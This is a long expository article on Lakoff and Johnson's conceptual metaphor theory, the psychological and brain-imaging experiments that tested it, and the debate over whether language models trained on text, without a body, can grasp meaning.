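# Conceptual metaphor theory and whether language models without bodies can grasp meaning

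## Two books, 1980 and 1999: abstract thought built from bodily experience

Conceptual metaphor theory is an account of how people think about things they cannot see or touch, such as time, love and argument. The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson set it out in two books, *Metaphors We Live By* (1980) and *Philosophy in the Flesh* (1999). On their view, people understand abstract matters through patterns they learned by moving, seeing and handling things. People say a price "rises", for instance, because they have often seen a pile get higher when someone adds to it.

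The theory bears on language models because they learn mainly from text and have no body. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that turns an input into an output. Its developers train it mainly to predict the next piece of text across a vast stock of writing. A training program compares each prediction with the piece that really follows, then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right prediction more likely. Inside the network, each word or part of a word becomes a list of numbers, and words that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar lists. Developers also train many current models on images or sound, but this does not give them a body. A language model can explain why prices rose and whether they may fall again, though it has never stacked anything or poured water into a glass. If Lakoff and Johnson are right about where people get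 such ideas, the model may be using our metaphors without understanding them.

### Metaphor as a habit of thought

Lakoff and Johnson claimed in 1980 that metaphor, which most people take to be an ornament of speech, is an ordinary way of thinking, and that everyday phrases show this. Their opening example is ARGUMENT IS WAR (capitals mark a conceptual metaphor, the habit of thought behind individual sentences). English speakers talk of attacking weak points, shooting down objections and defending positions. They also treat the other party as an opponent, plan a strategy, and switch to a new line of argument when one fails. Lakoff and Johnson ask the reader to imagine a culture where people treat an argument as a dance and aim for a balanced performance. We would probably not recognise this as arguing.

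Lakoff and Johnson called ARGUMENT IS WAR a structural metaphor, meaning one that organises a concept in terms of another. An orientational metaphor, such as HAPPY IS UP ("my spirits rose"), gives a concept a direction in space. They suggest that the bodily basis for HAPPY IS UP is posture, since sad people droop. An ontological metaphor treats something that is not a thing as if it were one. INFLATION IS AN ENTITY, for example, lets people talk of combating inflation or having too much of it.

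In an afterword to the 2003 edition, Lakoff and Johnson called this sorting artificial, because every metaphor carries structure across and creates entities, and many also orient. They also revised the war example. Readers had pointed out that children learn about arguments before they learn about wars, so Lakoff and Johnson now traced the metaphor to ARGUMENT IS STRUGGLE, which a child learns by physically struggling against a parent's hold and, before long, shouting as well. Struggle is a better candidate than war for a bodily foundation, because everyone has struggled, while most people know about war only from hearsay.

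Lakoff and Johnson's evidence in 1980 came from language, as they acknowledged. They had families of words with a physical and an abstract sense, and the two senses supported matching inferences. A balloon that rises is higher than it was, for example, and so is a rent that rises. They called their proposed bodily bases for the metaphors "suggestive and plausible, not definitive", and in 2003 they described them as having been a guess. By then they could list seven further kinds of evidence, including studies of gesture and psychological experiments. Anything that processes enough English can pick up regularities in its usage, so these regularities cannot by themselves distinguish a speaker who learned MORE IS UP by filling glasses from a system that learned it by reading.

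### LOVE IS A JOURNEY in full

*The Contemporary Theory of Metaphor* (Lakoff, 1993) gives the fullest worked example. People say that a relationship has hit a dead end or been a long, bumpy road, or that they are at a crossroads or spinning their wheels. Lakoff explains all of these expressions with one set of correspondences, which he calls a mapping. It runs from a familiar source domain, which supplies the structure, to a target domain, which people understand in terms of the source.

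| Source domain: journeys | Target domain: love |
|---|---|
| the travellers | the lovers |
| their vehicle | the relationship |
| their common destinations | their common goals in life |
| impediments to travel | difficulties in the relationship |

The mapping is this table. "LOVE IS A JOURNEY" is only its label, and Lakoff complains that people often confuse the two.

When one lover tells the other, "We're stuck," both can reason from what they know about travel. Travellers in a stuck vehicle can try to get it moving, by repairing it or getting it past the obstacle; they can stay in it and give up on arriving; or they can get out and leave it. Staying takes the least effort, but they won't arrive. By the mapping in the table, the couple can work on the relationship, stay in it and give up on what they wanted from life together, or end it. Staying is again the easiest choice, but it abandons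 their goals. People don't have to learn this last point as a separate fact about love, because it carries over from what they know about travel. In this sense, Lakoff holds, the metaphor is a means of reasoning.

Lakoff adds two observations that suggest the mapping is more than a list of idioms. First, it covers vehicles in general. Cars supply "spinning our wheels", trains "off the track", boats "on the rocks" and planes "bailing out". He reports that the hundreds of conventional mappings studied so far are all at this general level. Second, people immediately understand new phrases that fit the correspondences. Dictionaries don't list the fast lane as a term for love, but when a singer puts a love affair in the fast lane of a freeway, listeners gather that it is exciting and may end badly.

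Lakoff and Johnson conclude that a single concrete concept never fits an abstract one exactly enough to define it, so people use several for each. Time is like money in some ways, for example, but nobody can get back an hour that went badly. People treat ideas as living things when they talk about conceiving them, and as objects when they talk about packing them into words.

### Image schemas, and what a mapping may carry over

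In 1987, Johnson's *The Body in the Mind* and Lakoff's *Women, Fire, and Dangerous Things* added a smaller unit to the theory, the image schema, which is a simple recurring pattern of bodily experience with its own logic. The CONTAINER schema consists of an inside, a boundary and an outside, none of which makes sense without the other two. It doesn't specify size, shape or material, so it fits a cup, a room or a football field. Lakoff and Johnson note that people also impose it on sounds and movements, as when a baseball coach talks about what happens inside one part of a swing.

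The logic of containment is that if A is in B, and B is in C, then A is in C. For example, a coin in a purse in a drawer is in the drawer. According to Lakoff and Johnson, nobody has to deduce this, because anyone who pictures the arrangement can see it.

Lakoff then applies the schema to categories, which English speakers also talk about as containers when they say that things fall into a category or are taken out of it. If Socrates is in the category of men, and the category of men is in the category of mortals, then Socrates is in the category of mortals. On this account, the textbook syllogism has the same structure as the example of the coin and the drawer. A logician would distinguish two relations here, since Socrates is a member of the class of men while the class of men is a part of the class of mortals, but the schema treats both as being inside. Lakoff and Johnson acknowledge a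 drawback of the container picture in the 1999 book. Real categories have typical and marginal members and blurred edges, which a person who thinks of categories as boxes will overlook.

A rival explanation is that the mind has one abstract pattern for "being inside" that applies equally to drawers and categories, so neither is a metaphor for the other. Lakoff considers this for a parallel case, LINEAR SCALES ARE PATHS. Someone who has driven from San Francisco to Chicago has passed Denver, and someone with exactly 50 dollars in the bank has 40. The two inferences have the same form, and he grants that a neutral pattern would be enough to explain them. But he points out that people say John is "ahead of" Bill in intelligence. "Ahead" has to do with heads and the way they face, so he finds it bizarre to call the word neutral. That is a good argument about where the usage came from, but a weaker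 one about what happens in a speaker's mind today, because a word can start out spatial and later acquire a second meaning that people use without thinking of the first.

Under Lakoff's invariance principle, a metaphor preserves the image-schema structure of the source domain as far as this is consistent with the structure that the target domain already has. Interiors map to interiors, and the start of a path maps to a start. The principle also limits what a mapping carries over. In Lakoff's example, English treats a kick as an object that one person gives another. The recipient does not have the kick afterwards, as they would a book, because people already know that actions are over once they have happened. Similarly, you can give someone information and still have it.

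If the target domain can override part of a mapping, as the principle holds, then people know something about the target that did not come from the metaphor. In the 2003 afterword, Lakoff and Johnson drop the override as an "ugly idea" and propose that the brain never learns a link that would contradict the target, since the two activities would inhibit each other. This proposal has the same difficulty, because a link can contradict the target only if people already know something about it.

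### The 1999 book and its opponent

*Philosophy in the Flesh* opens by claiming that the mind is inherently embodied, thought is mostly unconscious, and abstract concepts are largely metaphorical. By then Lakoff and Johnson had proposed how people acquire these metaphors, drawing on Joseph Grady's 1997 Berkeley dissertation, which broke complex metaphors down into primary ones. A primary metaphor is a basic mapping that a child learns because two experiences keep occurring together. A baby held affectionately also feels the parent's warmth, so the child comes to link affection with warmth, and the adult calls someone warm or a block of ice. MORE IS UP comes from seeing the level rise as a glass is filled.

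Another linguist, Christopher Johnson, studied how children learn to use the word "see". According to Lakoff and Johnson's afterword, children first use it only for vision. They then use it in sentences such as "See what I spilled", where seeing and finding out are the same event, and only later say "See what I mean" about something invisible. Lakoff and Johnson propose that two groups of neurons that are repeatedly active together grow connections, and that those connections are the metaphor. Since human bodies and early childhoods are much alike, they expect many primary metaphors to be universal. Complex metaphors combine primary ones with local knowledge and vary between cultures. Lakoff analysed the "glass ceiling" in a talk summarised in the Association for Psychological Science's *How Brains Think*. In his analysis, success is a height, the ceiling is an impediment, and it is glass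 because KNOWING IS SEEING and the people beneath it can see what they are not allowed to reach.

The 1999 book argues against a view of the mind that Lakoff had once worked within, which he describes in an Edge interview also titled *Philosophy in the Flesh* (1999). The philosopher Hilary Putnam had proposed functionalism, the view that one can study the mind through the operations it performs, independently of the brain and body. This view was accompanied by the idea that a computer program can adequately model those operations by manipulating meaningless formal symbols, responding only to their form and never to what they stand for. Lakoff objects that nobody arrived at this picture by experiment, and that it rules out in advance any concept that is metaphorical or that depends on the sensorimotor system (the senses and the control of movement).

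He and Johnson counter it with findings about concepts that do seem to depend on the body. Colour is their clearest case. A banana reflects quite different light in daylight and under a lamp, yet it looks yellow in both. They argue that the difference between a central red and a purplish one comes from the eye's colour cones and the neural wiring behind them, and that nothing in the surfaces of things corresponds to it. They make a similar case for everyday categories. People can picture a chair and know how to sit on one, but they can do neither with furniture in general. Lakoff and Johnson then make a much stronger claim, that an embodied concept is a neural structure that is "actually part of, or makes use of, the sensorimotor system of our brains".

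These findings count against the idea that human concepts simply mirror categories already in the world, but a functionalist can accept that. Functionalists can agree that creatures with other eyes would have other colours, and still hold that whatever organisation our eyes and hands have produced could run in some other material. The findings concern why human concepts have the structure they have, whereas functionalism concerns what could have a concept with that structure. Language models also don't closely match the view the 1999 book criticises, since they work with graded numbers learned from examples rather than rules that someone wrote for symbols. But Lakoff's complaint that nothing connects the symbols to a body still applies to a model trained on text alone.

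### A program that read economic news by simulating movement

The evidence Lakoff and Johnson prized most was a computer program that Srini Narayanan wrote for his 1997 doctoral dissertation at Berkeley, where he belonged to a group that Lakoff ran with the computer scientist Jerome Feldman. The program interpreted short news items about economic policy by simulating bodily movement and applying the result to the economy.

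Narayanan began with models of motor control. His model of walking is roughly a loop. If the walker is ready and can see, it takes a step. If it cannot see, it tests its footing, then steps or shifts position depending on what it finds. The loop repeats until the walker arrives, and the simulation tracks quantities such as energy and distance covered. Narayanan built the models from Petri nets, which are diagrams of conditions and events in which an event can happen once its conditions hold. He represented economic policy separately, as a network of probabilities, and wrote mappings between the motor models and this network. In these mappings, the government is the walker, and taking a step is carrying out a policy.

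One of his inputs was a headline about the Indian government stumbling while carrying out a liberalisation plan. The program ran the walking model with a stumble in it and passed the consequences to the economic network. The program's output listed failure of the plan as an outcome, with a value of 0.6. Lakoff and Johnson discuss another of his sentences, "France fell into a recession and Germany pulled it out." Here nations are understood as people and a recession as a hole. Someone who falls into a hole has lost control, may be hurt and cannot get out alone. Whoever pulls them out must use force and has strength or leverage that they lack. In the economic domain, force stands for money. So a reader infers, without being told, that France could not recover alone and that Germany spent money to help.

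This was a small demonstration. Narayanan (1999), in *Moving Right Along*, states that the program took its newspaper stories in "pre-parsed" form, meaning that someone had already worked out their grammar. A critical reading of the dissertation on the blog Academic Logbook, *Srinivas Sankara Narayanan* (2011), describes the test in more detail. The test set was nine snippets totaling 116 words. Narayanan translated each one into the program's notation by hand and supplied facts it lacked, such as that the NAFTA trade agreement affects Mexico. The subject was always economic policy, so the program never had to work out whether "stumble" was a metaphor. Narayanan judged the answers against his own intuitions, and they mostly agreed. The program still shows that a model of movement can produce some abstract inferences, but it cannot settle whether people's brains produce them the same way.

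In Sowa (1999), *Review of Philosophy in the Flesh*, the computer scientist John Sowa said that the Berkeley programs gave real content to the phrase "embodied mind". But he found the word "neural" hard to justify because their machinery was "mostly classical". He pointed out that engineers commonly use Petri nets to simulate operating systems, and that the learning networks in the group's other programs bore only a remote resemblance to neurons. He suggested the name "Virtual Reality Theory of Language". If Sowa is right, the main example in the case against functionalism was an ordinary computer, with no body, drawing the inferences that were supposed to need one. Lakoff could correctly answer that the program borrowed its models from creatures that walk. He could also answer that the program understood nothing, but that is the point in dispute, and Lakoff and Narayanan returned to it much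 later in *The Neural Mind*.

### Three claims inside the theory

Lakoff and Johnson usually argue for their position as a whole, but it contains at least three claims that could be true or false separately. The division and the names are this reference's own.

The origin claim is that abstract concepts first arise from bodily experience, as in the examples of the baby in warm arms and the rising water. The claim is about human development, and it leaves open whether something else could acquire the same concepts in another way, for instance from the writings of people who had the experiences.

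According to the structure claim, abstract concepts have the form of image schemas and of mappings from bodily domains. The standard example is the syllogism, understood as a set of nested containers. If the claim is true and this form leaves traces in how people write, a system that learns from text might pick up the form without any physical experience of containers.

The reuse claim is that a person draws on the sensorimotor system each time they understand an abstract concept. It is the strongest of the three claims and became prominent late. In 1993 Lakoff still argued that mappings are fixed correspondences, which people may or may not activate, and that "arrive" in "the time for action has arrived" has an established second meaning. Ten years later Lakoff and Johnson wrote that people typically draw metaphorical conclusions by enacting the source domain, using parts of the brain that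 also serve perception and movement. A child could learn MORE IS UP from watching water rise in a glass, keep its structure for life, and at forty understand "rents have risen" without any such enactment. The reuse claim would then be false even though the origin and structure claims were true. If the reuse claim is true, a model trained only on text is doing something different from a human reader even when the two give the same answer, and the difference should appear in people's reaction times and brain activity.

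## Testing the theory on people, 1996 to 2026

If people can understand "rents have risen" or "she had a rough day" without drawing on sight or touch, then a language model's lack of these senses does not by itself show that it fails to understand such sentences. Experiments can test whether people do draw on them, but in 1996 the psychologist Gregory Murphy argued that conceptual metaphor theory was supported by too few experiments of the right kind.

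### Murphy's objection and Gibbs's reply

Murphy complained that the evidence was circular. Lakoff and Johnson noticed that English speakers talk about arguments in the language of war, and inferred that they think of arguments as war. To support this, they pointed to more phrases of the same kind, which gave no new evidence to anyone who doubted inferring thought from speech.

In *Space for thinking*, the psychologist Daniel Casasanto (2010) describes Murphy's alternative, that the same words may suit both space and time because the two are alike in some respects, such as having an order and an extent. A person could then have independent concepts of space and time. Murphy held that this explanation was simpler and that people should prefer it without evidence from outside language.

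Murphy also distinguished a strong and a weak version of the theory. In the strong version, people have no separate concept of love and understand it only in terms of journeys. Murphy thought this version was not fully coherent, and it is hard to see how such a person could tell a love affair from a trip. In the weak version, people do have a concept of love, but the metaphor has shaped it. Murphy accepted that this was possible, but pointed out that English speakers also treat love as an opponent, a hidden object, a valuable commodity and a kind of insanity. These metaphors support different conclusions, so something other than the metaphors must determine which conclusions people draw.

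Raymond Gibbs, a psychologist who defends the theory, replied that people form temporary concepts to suit the occasion, so one metaphor can shape a couple's concept of love when they discuss their plans and another when they discuss jealousy. This removes the need for a single consistent concept of love, but it doesn't resolve the circularity. People's own sense of why a phrase means what it does doesn't help much either. Murphy cited work by Boaz Keysar and Bridget Bly suggesting that people construct such explanations once they know the meaning.

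### Judging time by the length of a line

Lera Boroditsky published some of the first experiments testing the theory in 2000. She got people to think about space either as something they move through or as a place where objects move past one another. They then found it easier to interpret sentences about time that took the same perspective, such as "we're approaching Christmas" for people who had imagined themselves moving. Thinking about time first did not help with sentences about space. But Casasanto points out that her participants may have connected space with time only because the task involved language.

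Casasanto and Boroditsky (2008), in *Time in the mind*, used tasks that contained no sentences. In one, participants watched a line grow across a screen and disappear at its full length. They then clicked a mouse to reproduce either the line's length or its duration. The experimenters varied length and duration independently, so participants judging duration would have done best to ignore length, but they couldn't. When durations were the same on average, they judged that longer lines had lasted longer. Duration had no comparable effect on their judgements of length.

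In an early version of the experiment, participants knew before each trial whether they would have to reproduce the length or the duration. Length still accounted for 82 per cent of the variation in average duration estimates, while duration accounted for 1 per cent of the variation in average length estimates. Because these figures are based on averages, they measure how regular the effect was, not how large. Participants were otherwise good at judging duration. Casasanto, Fotakopoulou and Boroditsky (2010), in *Space and Time in the Child's Mind*, found the same asymmetry in children.

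The asymmetry roughly matches English usage, in which people describe time in terms of space more than the reverse (though "it's an hour away" is an exception). Murphy's alternative does not easily explain it, because if space and time were merely similar, each should affect the other. Cai and Connell (2012) discuss a different rival account, in which the mind uses a single representation for both, and time can affect space as strongly as space affects time, or more strongly, depending on the circumstances. The asymmetry may arise only because people see the length of a line more precisely than they sense its duration, so that the clearer impression biases the vaguer one. Cai and Connell acknowledged that the evidence up to then favoured the metaphor account.

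Even if the metaphor account is right, the line experiments test only a small part of the theory. They show that people judge longer lines to last longer. Lakoff claimed that people draw a whole set of conclusions about a relationship by thinking of travellers in a stuck vehicle, and no experiment with lines can show that people reason like that.

### Left-handers and the good side

English speakers hear phrases like "a long time" from infancy, so they might have learned to connect time with length from language rather than from bodily experience. To separate the two, Casasanto looked for a connection that people should learn from their bodies but not from language. English associates right with good, as in "the right answer" and "my right-hand man", and left with bad, as in "two left feet" for a clumsy dancer. French, German and Latin have similar associations. If people learn the link from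 language, everyone should favour the right. If they learn it from acting more easily on the side of their dominant hand, left-handers should favour the left.

In the first experiment of Casasanto (2009), *Embodiment of Abstract Concepts*, American students saw a cartoon character between two empty boxes. They learned that the character loved zebras and hated pandas, or the other way round. They then drew the loved animal in the box they thought suited good things, and the hated one in the other. Casasanto repeated this with Dutch students, then had another Dutch group answer aloud with the picture hidden. In a fourth experiment, Americans looked at pairs of alien creatures and chose the one that seemed more, or less, honest, intelligent, attractive or happy.

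| Task | Left-handers who favoured the left | Right-handers who favoured the right |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing animals, United States | 14 of 19 | 57 of 85 |
| Drawing animals, Netherlands | 10 of 14 | 57 of 86 |
| Placing animals aloud, Netherlands | 6 of 7 | 46 of 80 |
| Judging aliens, United States | 20 of 31 | 96 of 179 |

The last row leaves out 76 people who chose equally often from each side. When Casasanto put the boxes above and below the character instead, 89 per cent of left-handers and 83 per cent of right-handers put the good animal on top. So left-handers differed from right-handers only when choosing between left and right, where their dominant hands differ. Only one of the 100 Dutch students who drew the animals guessed that the experiment was about handedness. However, the samples of left-handers are small, and right-handers judging the aliens favoured the right only 54 per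 cent of the time.

Later work studied people with limited use of one hand. In *When left is "Right"* (2011), Casasanto and Chrysikou studied stroke patients who had been right-handed. Those with a disabled left hand still associated good with the right, while those with a disabled right hand associated it with the left. They also had healthy right-handers handle dominoes with a glove on one hand. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Are Your Values Right or Left?*, about 12 minutes of this changed people's choices. Two thirds of those who wore the glove on the right hand put the good animal on the left, while three quarters of those who wore it on the left hand put the good animal on the right.

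These experiments are good evidence that bodily experience can create a link between space and value that people do not learn from the language around them. But the preference is mild, and left-handers and right-handers can still agree about what honesty is. If wearing a glove for 12 minutes can reverse the link, the link can hardly be a large part of what anyone means by "good".

The result also does not extend to GOOD IS UP, which Lakoff and Johnson base partly on posture. Casasanto notes that people are quicker to recognise "polite" as a positive word when it appears at the top of a screen, and asks what bodily experience could have linked politeness to height. People might have learned the association from phrases like "high ideals", or from the thumbs-up gesture.

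### Rough days and the sense of touch

None of this shows that people use their senses each time they understand a metaphor, as the reuse claim says they do. Lacey, Stilla and Sathian (2012), in *Metaphorically feeling*, looked for such use with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity. The university's news release, Eastman (2012), *Hearing metaphors activates brain regions involved in sensory experience*, describes the method. Seven students listened to sentences with texture metaphors, such as "she had a rough day", and to plain sentences with the same meaning, such as "she had a bad day". They pressed a button as soon as they understood each one. In an earlier study, the researchers had found which parts of each student's brain responded to real textures. One of those parts, in the parietal operculum, was more active for the metaphors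 than for the plain sentences. Well-known language areas showed no such difference.

The sample of seven students is small. The scans also can't show whether the touch area helped the students understand "rough" or became active after they had understood it. The students responded to metaphors in 0.84 seconds on average and to plain sentences in 0.63 seconds, while the changes in blood flow take several seconds. There is also some dispute about whether the area is specific to touch, since the parietal lobe handles information from several senses. *Secondary somatosensory cortex of primates* (2020) supports Lacey's reading, placing the area in a part of the cortex that processes touch.

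Studies of movement metaphors disagree. Lisa Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2006) found that motor areas active when people watched an action were also active when they read literal phrases like "grasp the pen", but not metaphors like "grasp the idea". *A Review of Studies Supporting Metaphorical Embodiment* (2023) describes work by Boulenger, Hauk and Pulvermüller that did find activity in the arm region for "she grasped the idea" and in the leg region for "she kicked the habit". A study of the brain's electrical responses, *An Electrophysiological Abstractness Effect for Metaphorical Meaning Making* (2020), found that responses even to metaphors drawn from perception depended on how abstract the metaphors were. It concluded that metaphors do not carry sensorimotor information into abstract thought.

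### A well-known effect that 18 laboratories did not find

If understanding a sentence about movement uses the motor system, reading one should help or hinder a movement made at the same time. Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported such an effect in 2002 and called it the action-sentence compatibility effect. Participants judged whether sentences made sense, and answered by moving a hand towards or away from their body. "Art handed you the pen" describes a movement towards the reader, and "You handed Art the pen" describes one away. In the first experiment, with 35 people, responses were faster when the hand moved in the direction the sentence described. For sentences about physical objects, the effect was 155 milliseconds, compared with an average response time of about 1,766 milliseconds. Researchers often cited the finding in support of embodied theories of language.

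Some researchers then had trouble finding the effect. Megan Papesh reported nine experiments, eight of which failed to find it. Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021) organised a much larger test, reported in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*. Glenberg also took part, so the team included both discoverers of the effect. Before collecting data, the group published its methods and predictions and said it would treat any effect under 50 milliseconds as negligible. Eighteen laboratories contributed usable data from 1,278 people.

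The participants held down a button while they listened to a sentence through headphones. If it made sense, they let go and pressed a key nearer to them or farther away, depending on the colour of a square on the screen. The main measure was how soon they let go. These are the averages for the 12 laboratories with native English speakers, in milliseconds:

| | Response towards the body | Response away from the body |
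|---|---|---|
| Sentence about movement towards the listener | 1,928 | 1,929 |
| Sentence about movement away from the listener | 1,941 | 1,942 |

The two matching conditions average 1,935 milliseconds, as do the two that don't match. No laboratory found a statistically significant effect, including the six that tested proficient non-native speakers.

Morey and colleagues warn against treating this result as a refutation of embodied theories. They tested one version of one task, and other behavioural and brain-imaging methods still point to some role for the motor system. That is fair, but a sentence about handing over a pen should be an easy case for these theories. If people understand abstract ideas partly by re-enacting physical actions, they should do at least as much re-enacting to understand sentences about the actions themselves, and this task had provided some of the clearest evidence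 that they do.

### Understanding words for a sense one lacks

Brain activity during a task doesn't show that the task requires that activity. A more direct test is whether people who have never had a sense can understand metaphors based on it. *The Understanding of Visual Metaphors by the Congenitally Blind*, a 2018 study by Minervino and colleagues, tested this with people blind from birth. If understanding a visual metaphor means re-creating an experience of seeing, they should have trouble, since they have none to re-create. Phillips, Grenoble and Mason (2023), in *The unembodied metaphor*, cite the study among the evidence that people born blind or deaf have no deficit in using or understanding metaphors based on the sense they lack.

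Touch might still be special, since nearly everyone has it. Phillips and colleagues therefore tested Kim, a 43-year-old American woman born without any sense of touch, pain, temperature or pressure. She also has to look to know where her limbs are. She completed short stories by choosing one of four idioms for each. In one story, Liza gets five thousand dollars off the price of a car, and the right answer is that she "drove a hard bargain". A wrong answer, "made a rough guess", also contains a touch word, so Kim couldn't find the right answer just by looking for one.

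Kim got 29 of 30 touch idioms right. Her friends and family averaged 28.3, and strangers who took the test online and paid attention averaged 28.0. In nearly six hours of recorded conversation, she also used such language unprompted. She said someone was "having a hard time" and explained that a "gritty" person is "a little rough around the edges".

The same conversation shows where Kim lacked knowledge. When a carer told her that bits of paper towel on her trousers were gritty, Kim was puzzled and asked if the carer meant like rocks. She also insisted that grits, the maize porridge, must be gritty because of their name. Her mother, who has felt them in her mouth, said they aren't. Kim explained that her definitions of such words came "strictly from what other people have told me".

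Kim is one person, and choosing the usual idiom tests whether she knows how people talk. She also sees and hears well and can move, so she can look at a rough surface or listen to a hard object being struck. Her case therefore can't show what someone with no senses at all would understand. But it shows that a person can learn to use touch metaphors normally without ever having felt anything by touch, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that understanding them requires re-creating a feeling.

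### How the three claims stand

The evidence supports the origin claim, but bodily experience is only one source of these mappings. The handedness experiments show that people can learn a mapping from bodily experience even when it conflicts with their language. People can also learn mappings from language. Casasanto reports that training people to use new spatial metaphors for time changes how they estimate durations. In *The long and small of it*, Casasanto, Fotakopoulou and colleagues (2026) compared English speakers, who mostly call a night long, with Greek speakers, who tend to call it big. Irrelevant spatial information affected the two groups' estimates differently, even though the tests involved no language. Bodily experience may still explain why people coined these metaphors, but a child who grows up hearing them may not need that experience to learn the connection.

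The best evidence for the structure claim is that space affects how people judge time even when nobody is talking. This goes beyond the evidence Lakoff and Johnson had in 1980 and answers part of Murphy's objection. But the evidence mostly concerns simple scales, such as longer and shorter or better and worse. The claim that people reason about categories with the logic of containers, or about love with the logic of journeys, rests much more on the analysis of language that Murphy criticised.

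The reuse claim has done worst. The imaging results conflict, the effect with the pen did not replicate, and Kim understands touch metaphors without any touch to reuse. Casasanto, whose experiments are among the best evidence for metaphorical thinking, also doubts the claim. Phillips and colleagues quote a 2015 review in which he and Tom Gijssels found "a Grand Canyon-sized gap" between researchers' confidence in embodied metaphor and the evidence for it. People may still reuse their senses to understand metaphors some of the time, as Lacey's seven students perhaps did. But a model's lack of a body would rule out understanding only if understanding required that reuse.

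## The dispute over models trained on text, 2020 to 2026

Kim has never felt a texture and uses touch metaphors as well as anyone, but she can see, hear and walk about. A model trained only on text can do none of these. So people who doubt that such models understand anything can give up the reuse claim and still have an argument:

1. People understand abstract concepts through source domains. They understand love, for example, partly through journeys.
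2. Source domains get their content from the body. People know what a journey is because they have travelled, got tired and been stuck.
3. A model trained only on text has no such experience. Where a person has journeys, it has more words, about roads and luggage.

If all three steps are true, the model has learned its metaphors from text rather than from bodily experience. It can write that a couple "at a crossroads" must choose, but it can connect "crossroads" only to other words.

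Lakoff supplied the first two steps. He told Edge that anything people can think or understand is "made possible by, and limited by" their bodies, brains and physical interactions with the world. Lakoff (2001) went further, writing that the embodiment of mind "has been established" and rejecting the idea that thought is disembodied symbol manipulation. That was overconfident, because much of the experimental support concerns simple scales. The third step comes from a separate debate about computers that predates language models.

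### The dictionary and the octopus

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean something to the computer itself, not only to the people who read its output. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry would lead only to more characters, so the learner would never find out what any of them meant.

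Harnad's solution requires direct experience for only some words. Someone who can already pick out horses and stripes by sight can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes", and will recognise the first zebra they meet. The new word gets its grounding from the old ones. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2016), Harnad and his colleagues calculated that about 1 per cent of a dictionary's words are enough to define all the rest. Second-hand knowledge is therefore normal on Harnad's account, and most of what anyone knows about zebras came from words. But on the same account, a model trained only on text has no grounding even for that 1 per cent.

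The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as the relation between the form of an utterance, such as marks or sounds, and what the speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. They argue that a system that learns only from form has no data from which to learn this relation.

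Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with a story. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well. When the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus replies with vague praise, which she accepts because she reads a meaning into it. Then she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. They hold that the octopus could not help, since it does not know what the words refer to.

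The bear example has held up poorly as a forecast about language models. Current models give sensible advice about bears and sticks, though they trained on a great deal of writing about both, while the octopus had only two people's messages. Bender has not changed her mind about what the models are, and in *Artificial Intelligence* she classes them among "synthetic media generating machines" (Bender, 2026). Her position is consistent, because under the 2020 paper's definition of meaning, a system trained on form cannot grasp meaning, however well it answers. But under that definition, the quality of the octopus's answer about the bear cannot be evidence for or against the argument.

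### What a body is supposed to add

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Anthony Chemero argues in his comment *LLMs differ from human cognition because they are not embodied* (2023) that a science of cognition must study humans as embodied, social animals in their material and cultural surroundings. The comment cites a volume of essays on the philosopher John Haugeland, who held that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn. In the University of Cincinnati's *AI not intelligent like its maker* (2023), Chemero also says that language models do not know what their own sentences mean. Haugeland's objection differs from Lakoff's, because a robot that had stacked boxes all its life would have the experience behind MORE IS UP but might still have nothing at stake if the pile fell over.

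Arthur Glenberg, whose pen effect 18 laboratories failed to replicate, and Cameron Jones made a case closer to Lakoff's in *It takes a body to understand the world*, an article in The Conversation. Their example is a paper sandwich wrapper. People know how it looks and feels and roughly what it weighs, so they can see that it could cover their hair or be scrunched into a ball for a game of hoops, even if nobody has written these uses down. A text-trained model should therefore do worst where the right answer depends on physical properties that people seldom mention. Unlike the octopus argument, this one makes a prediction that researchers can test.

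Lakoff returned to the subject in *The Neural Mind* (2025), written with Srini Narayanan, whose 1997 program read economic news. The psychologist Howard Gardner reports in *The Mind's New Science* (2025) their view that children learn simple metaphors through experience, before language and independently of it.

A baby experiences warmth and affection years before hearing "a warm person", while a text-trained model starts with the phrase. This difference matters a good deal for how human concepts develop, but less for whether the model understands, because people also learn some mappings from language, as shown by experiments in which they learned new metaphors for time. But those people had already lived in space and time. The reversed order is therefore a problem only if the model never acquires the content at all, which is the question raised by the second and third steps.

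*The Neural Mind* has an afterword titled "The Neural Mind versus Deep Learning AI", according to the University of Chicago Press's contents list. In "Is Architecture a Language?", published by Common Edge, a reviewer reports that Lakoff and Narayanan advise AI researchers to stop trying to mimic the structure of human thought and to use their programs on practical problems, such as those in medicine.

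Narayanan, who works at Google DeepMind, and four neuroscientists write in *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) that models interpret "heat" without ever feeling warmth, and that their understanding is statistical. They distinguish external embodiment, which is perceiving the world and acting on it, from internal embodiment, which is monitoring one's own bodily state and keeping it steady, as people do with temperature and blood sugar. Robots already have external embodiment to some extent, but the researchers know of no multimodal model that has been given internal embodiment. They write that a person who is asked "Where is the salt?" at dinner registers where they are sitting, prepares a hand movement and works out what the speaker wants, while a multimodal model has no internal model that would trigger any of this.

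Their remedy weakens the link between understanding and a biological body. McNulty (2026), in *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world*, explains that they ask engineers only for a better simulation of what internal states do for reasoning and behaviour, not for a replica of human neurobiology. If a simulated need would be enough, what matters is how the need affects the rest of the system, which a functionalist would accept.

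### Meaning as a place in a network

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill challenge the first step in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They hold that a concept's meaning comes largely from its conceptual role, which is how it relates to other concepts. Understanding "debt", for example, partly means knowing that somebody owes it to somebody else and that paying ends it. On this view, the concept of love is not based on the concept of a journey. Each has its own role, and the metaphorical mapping between them is one more relation. Lakoff already concedes part of this in his invariance principle, which lets the target domain override a metaphor.

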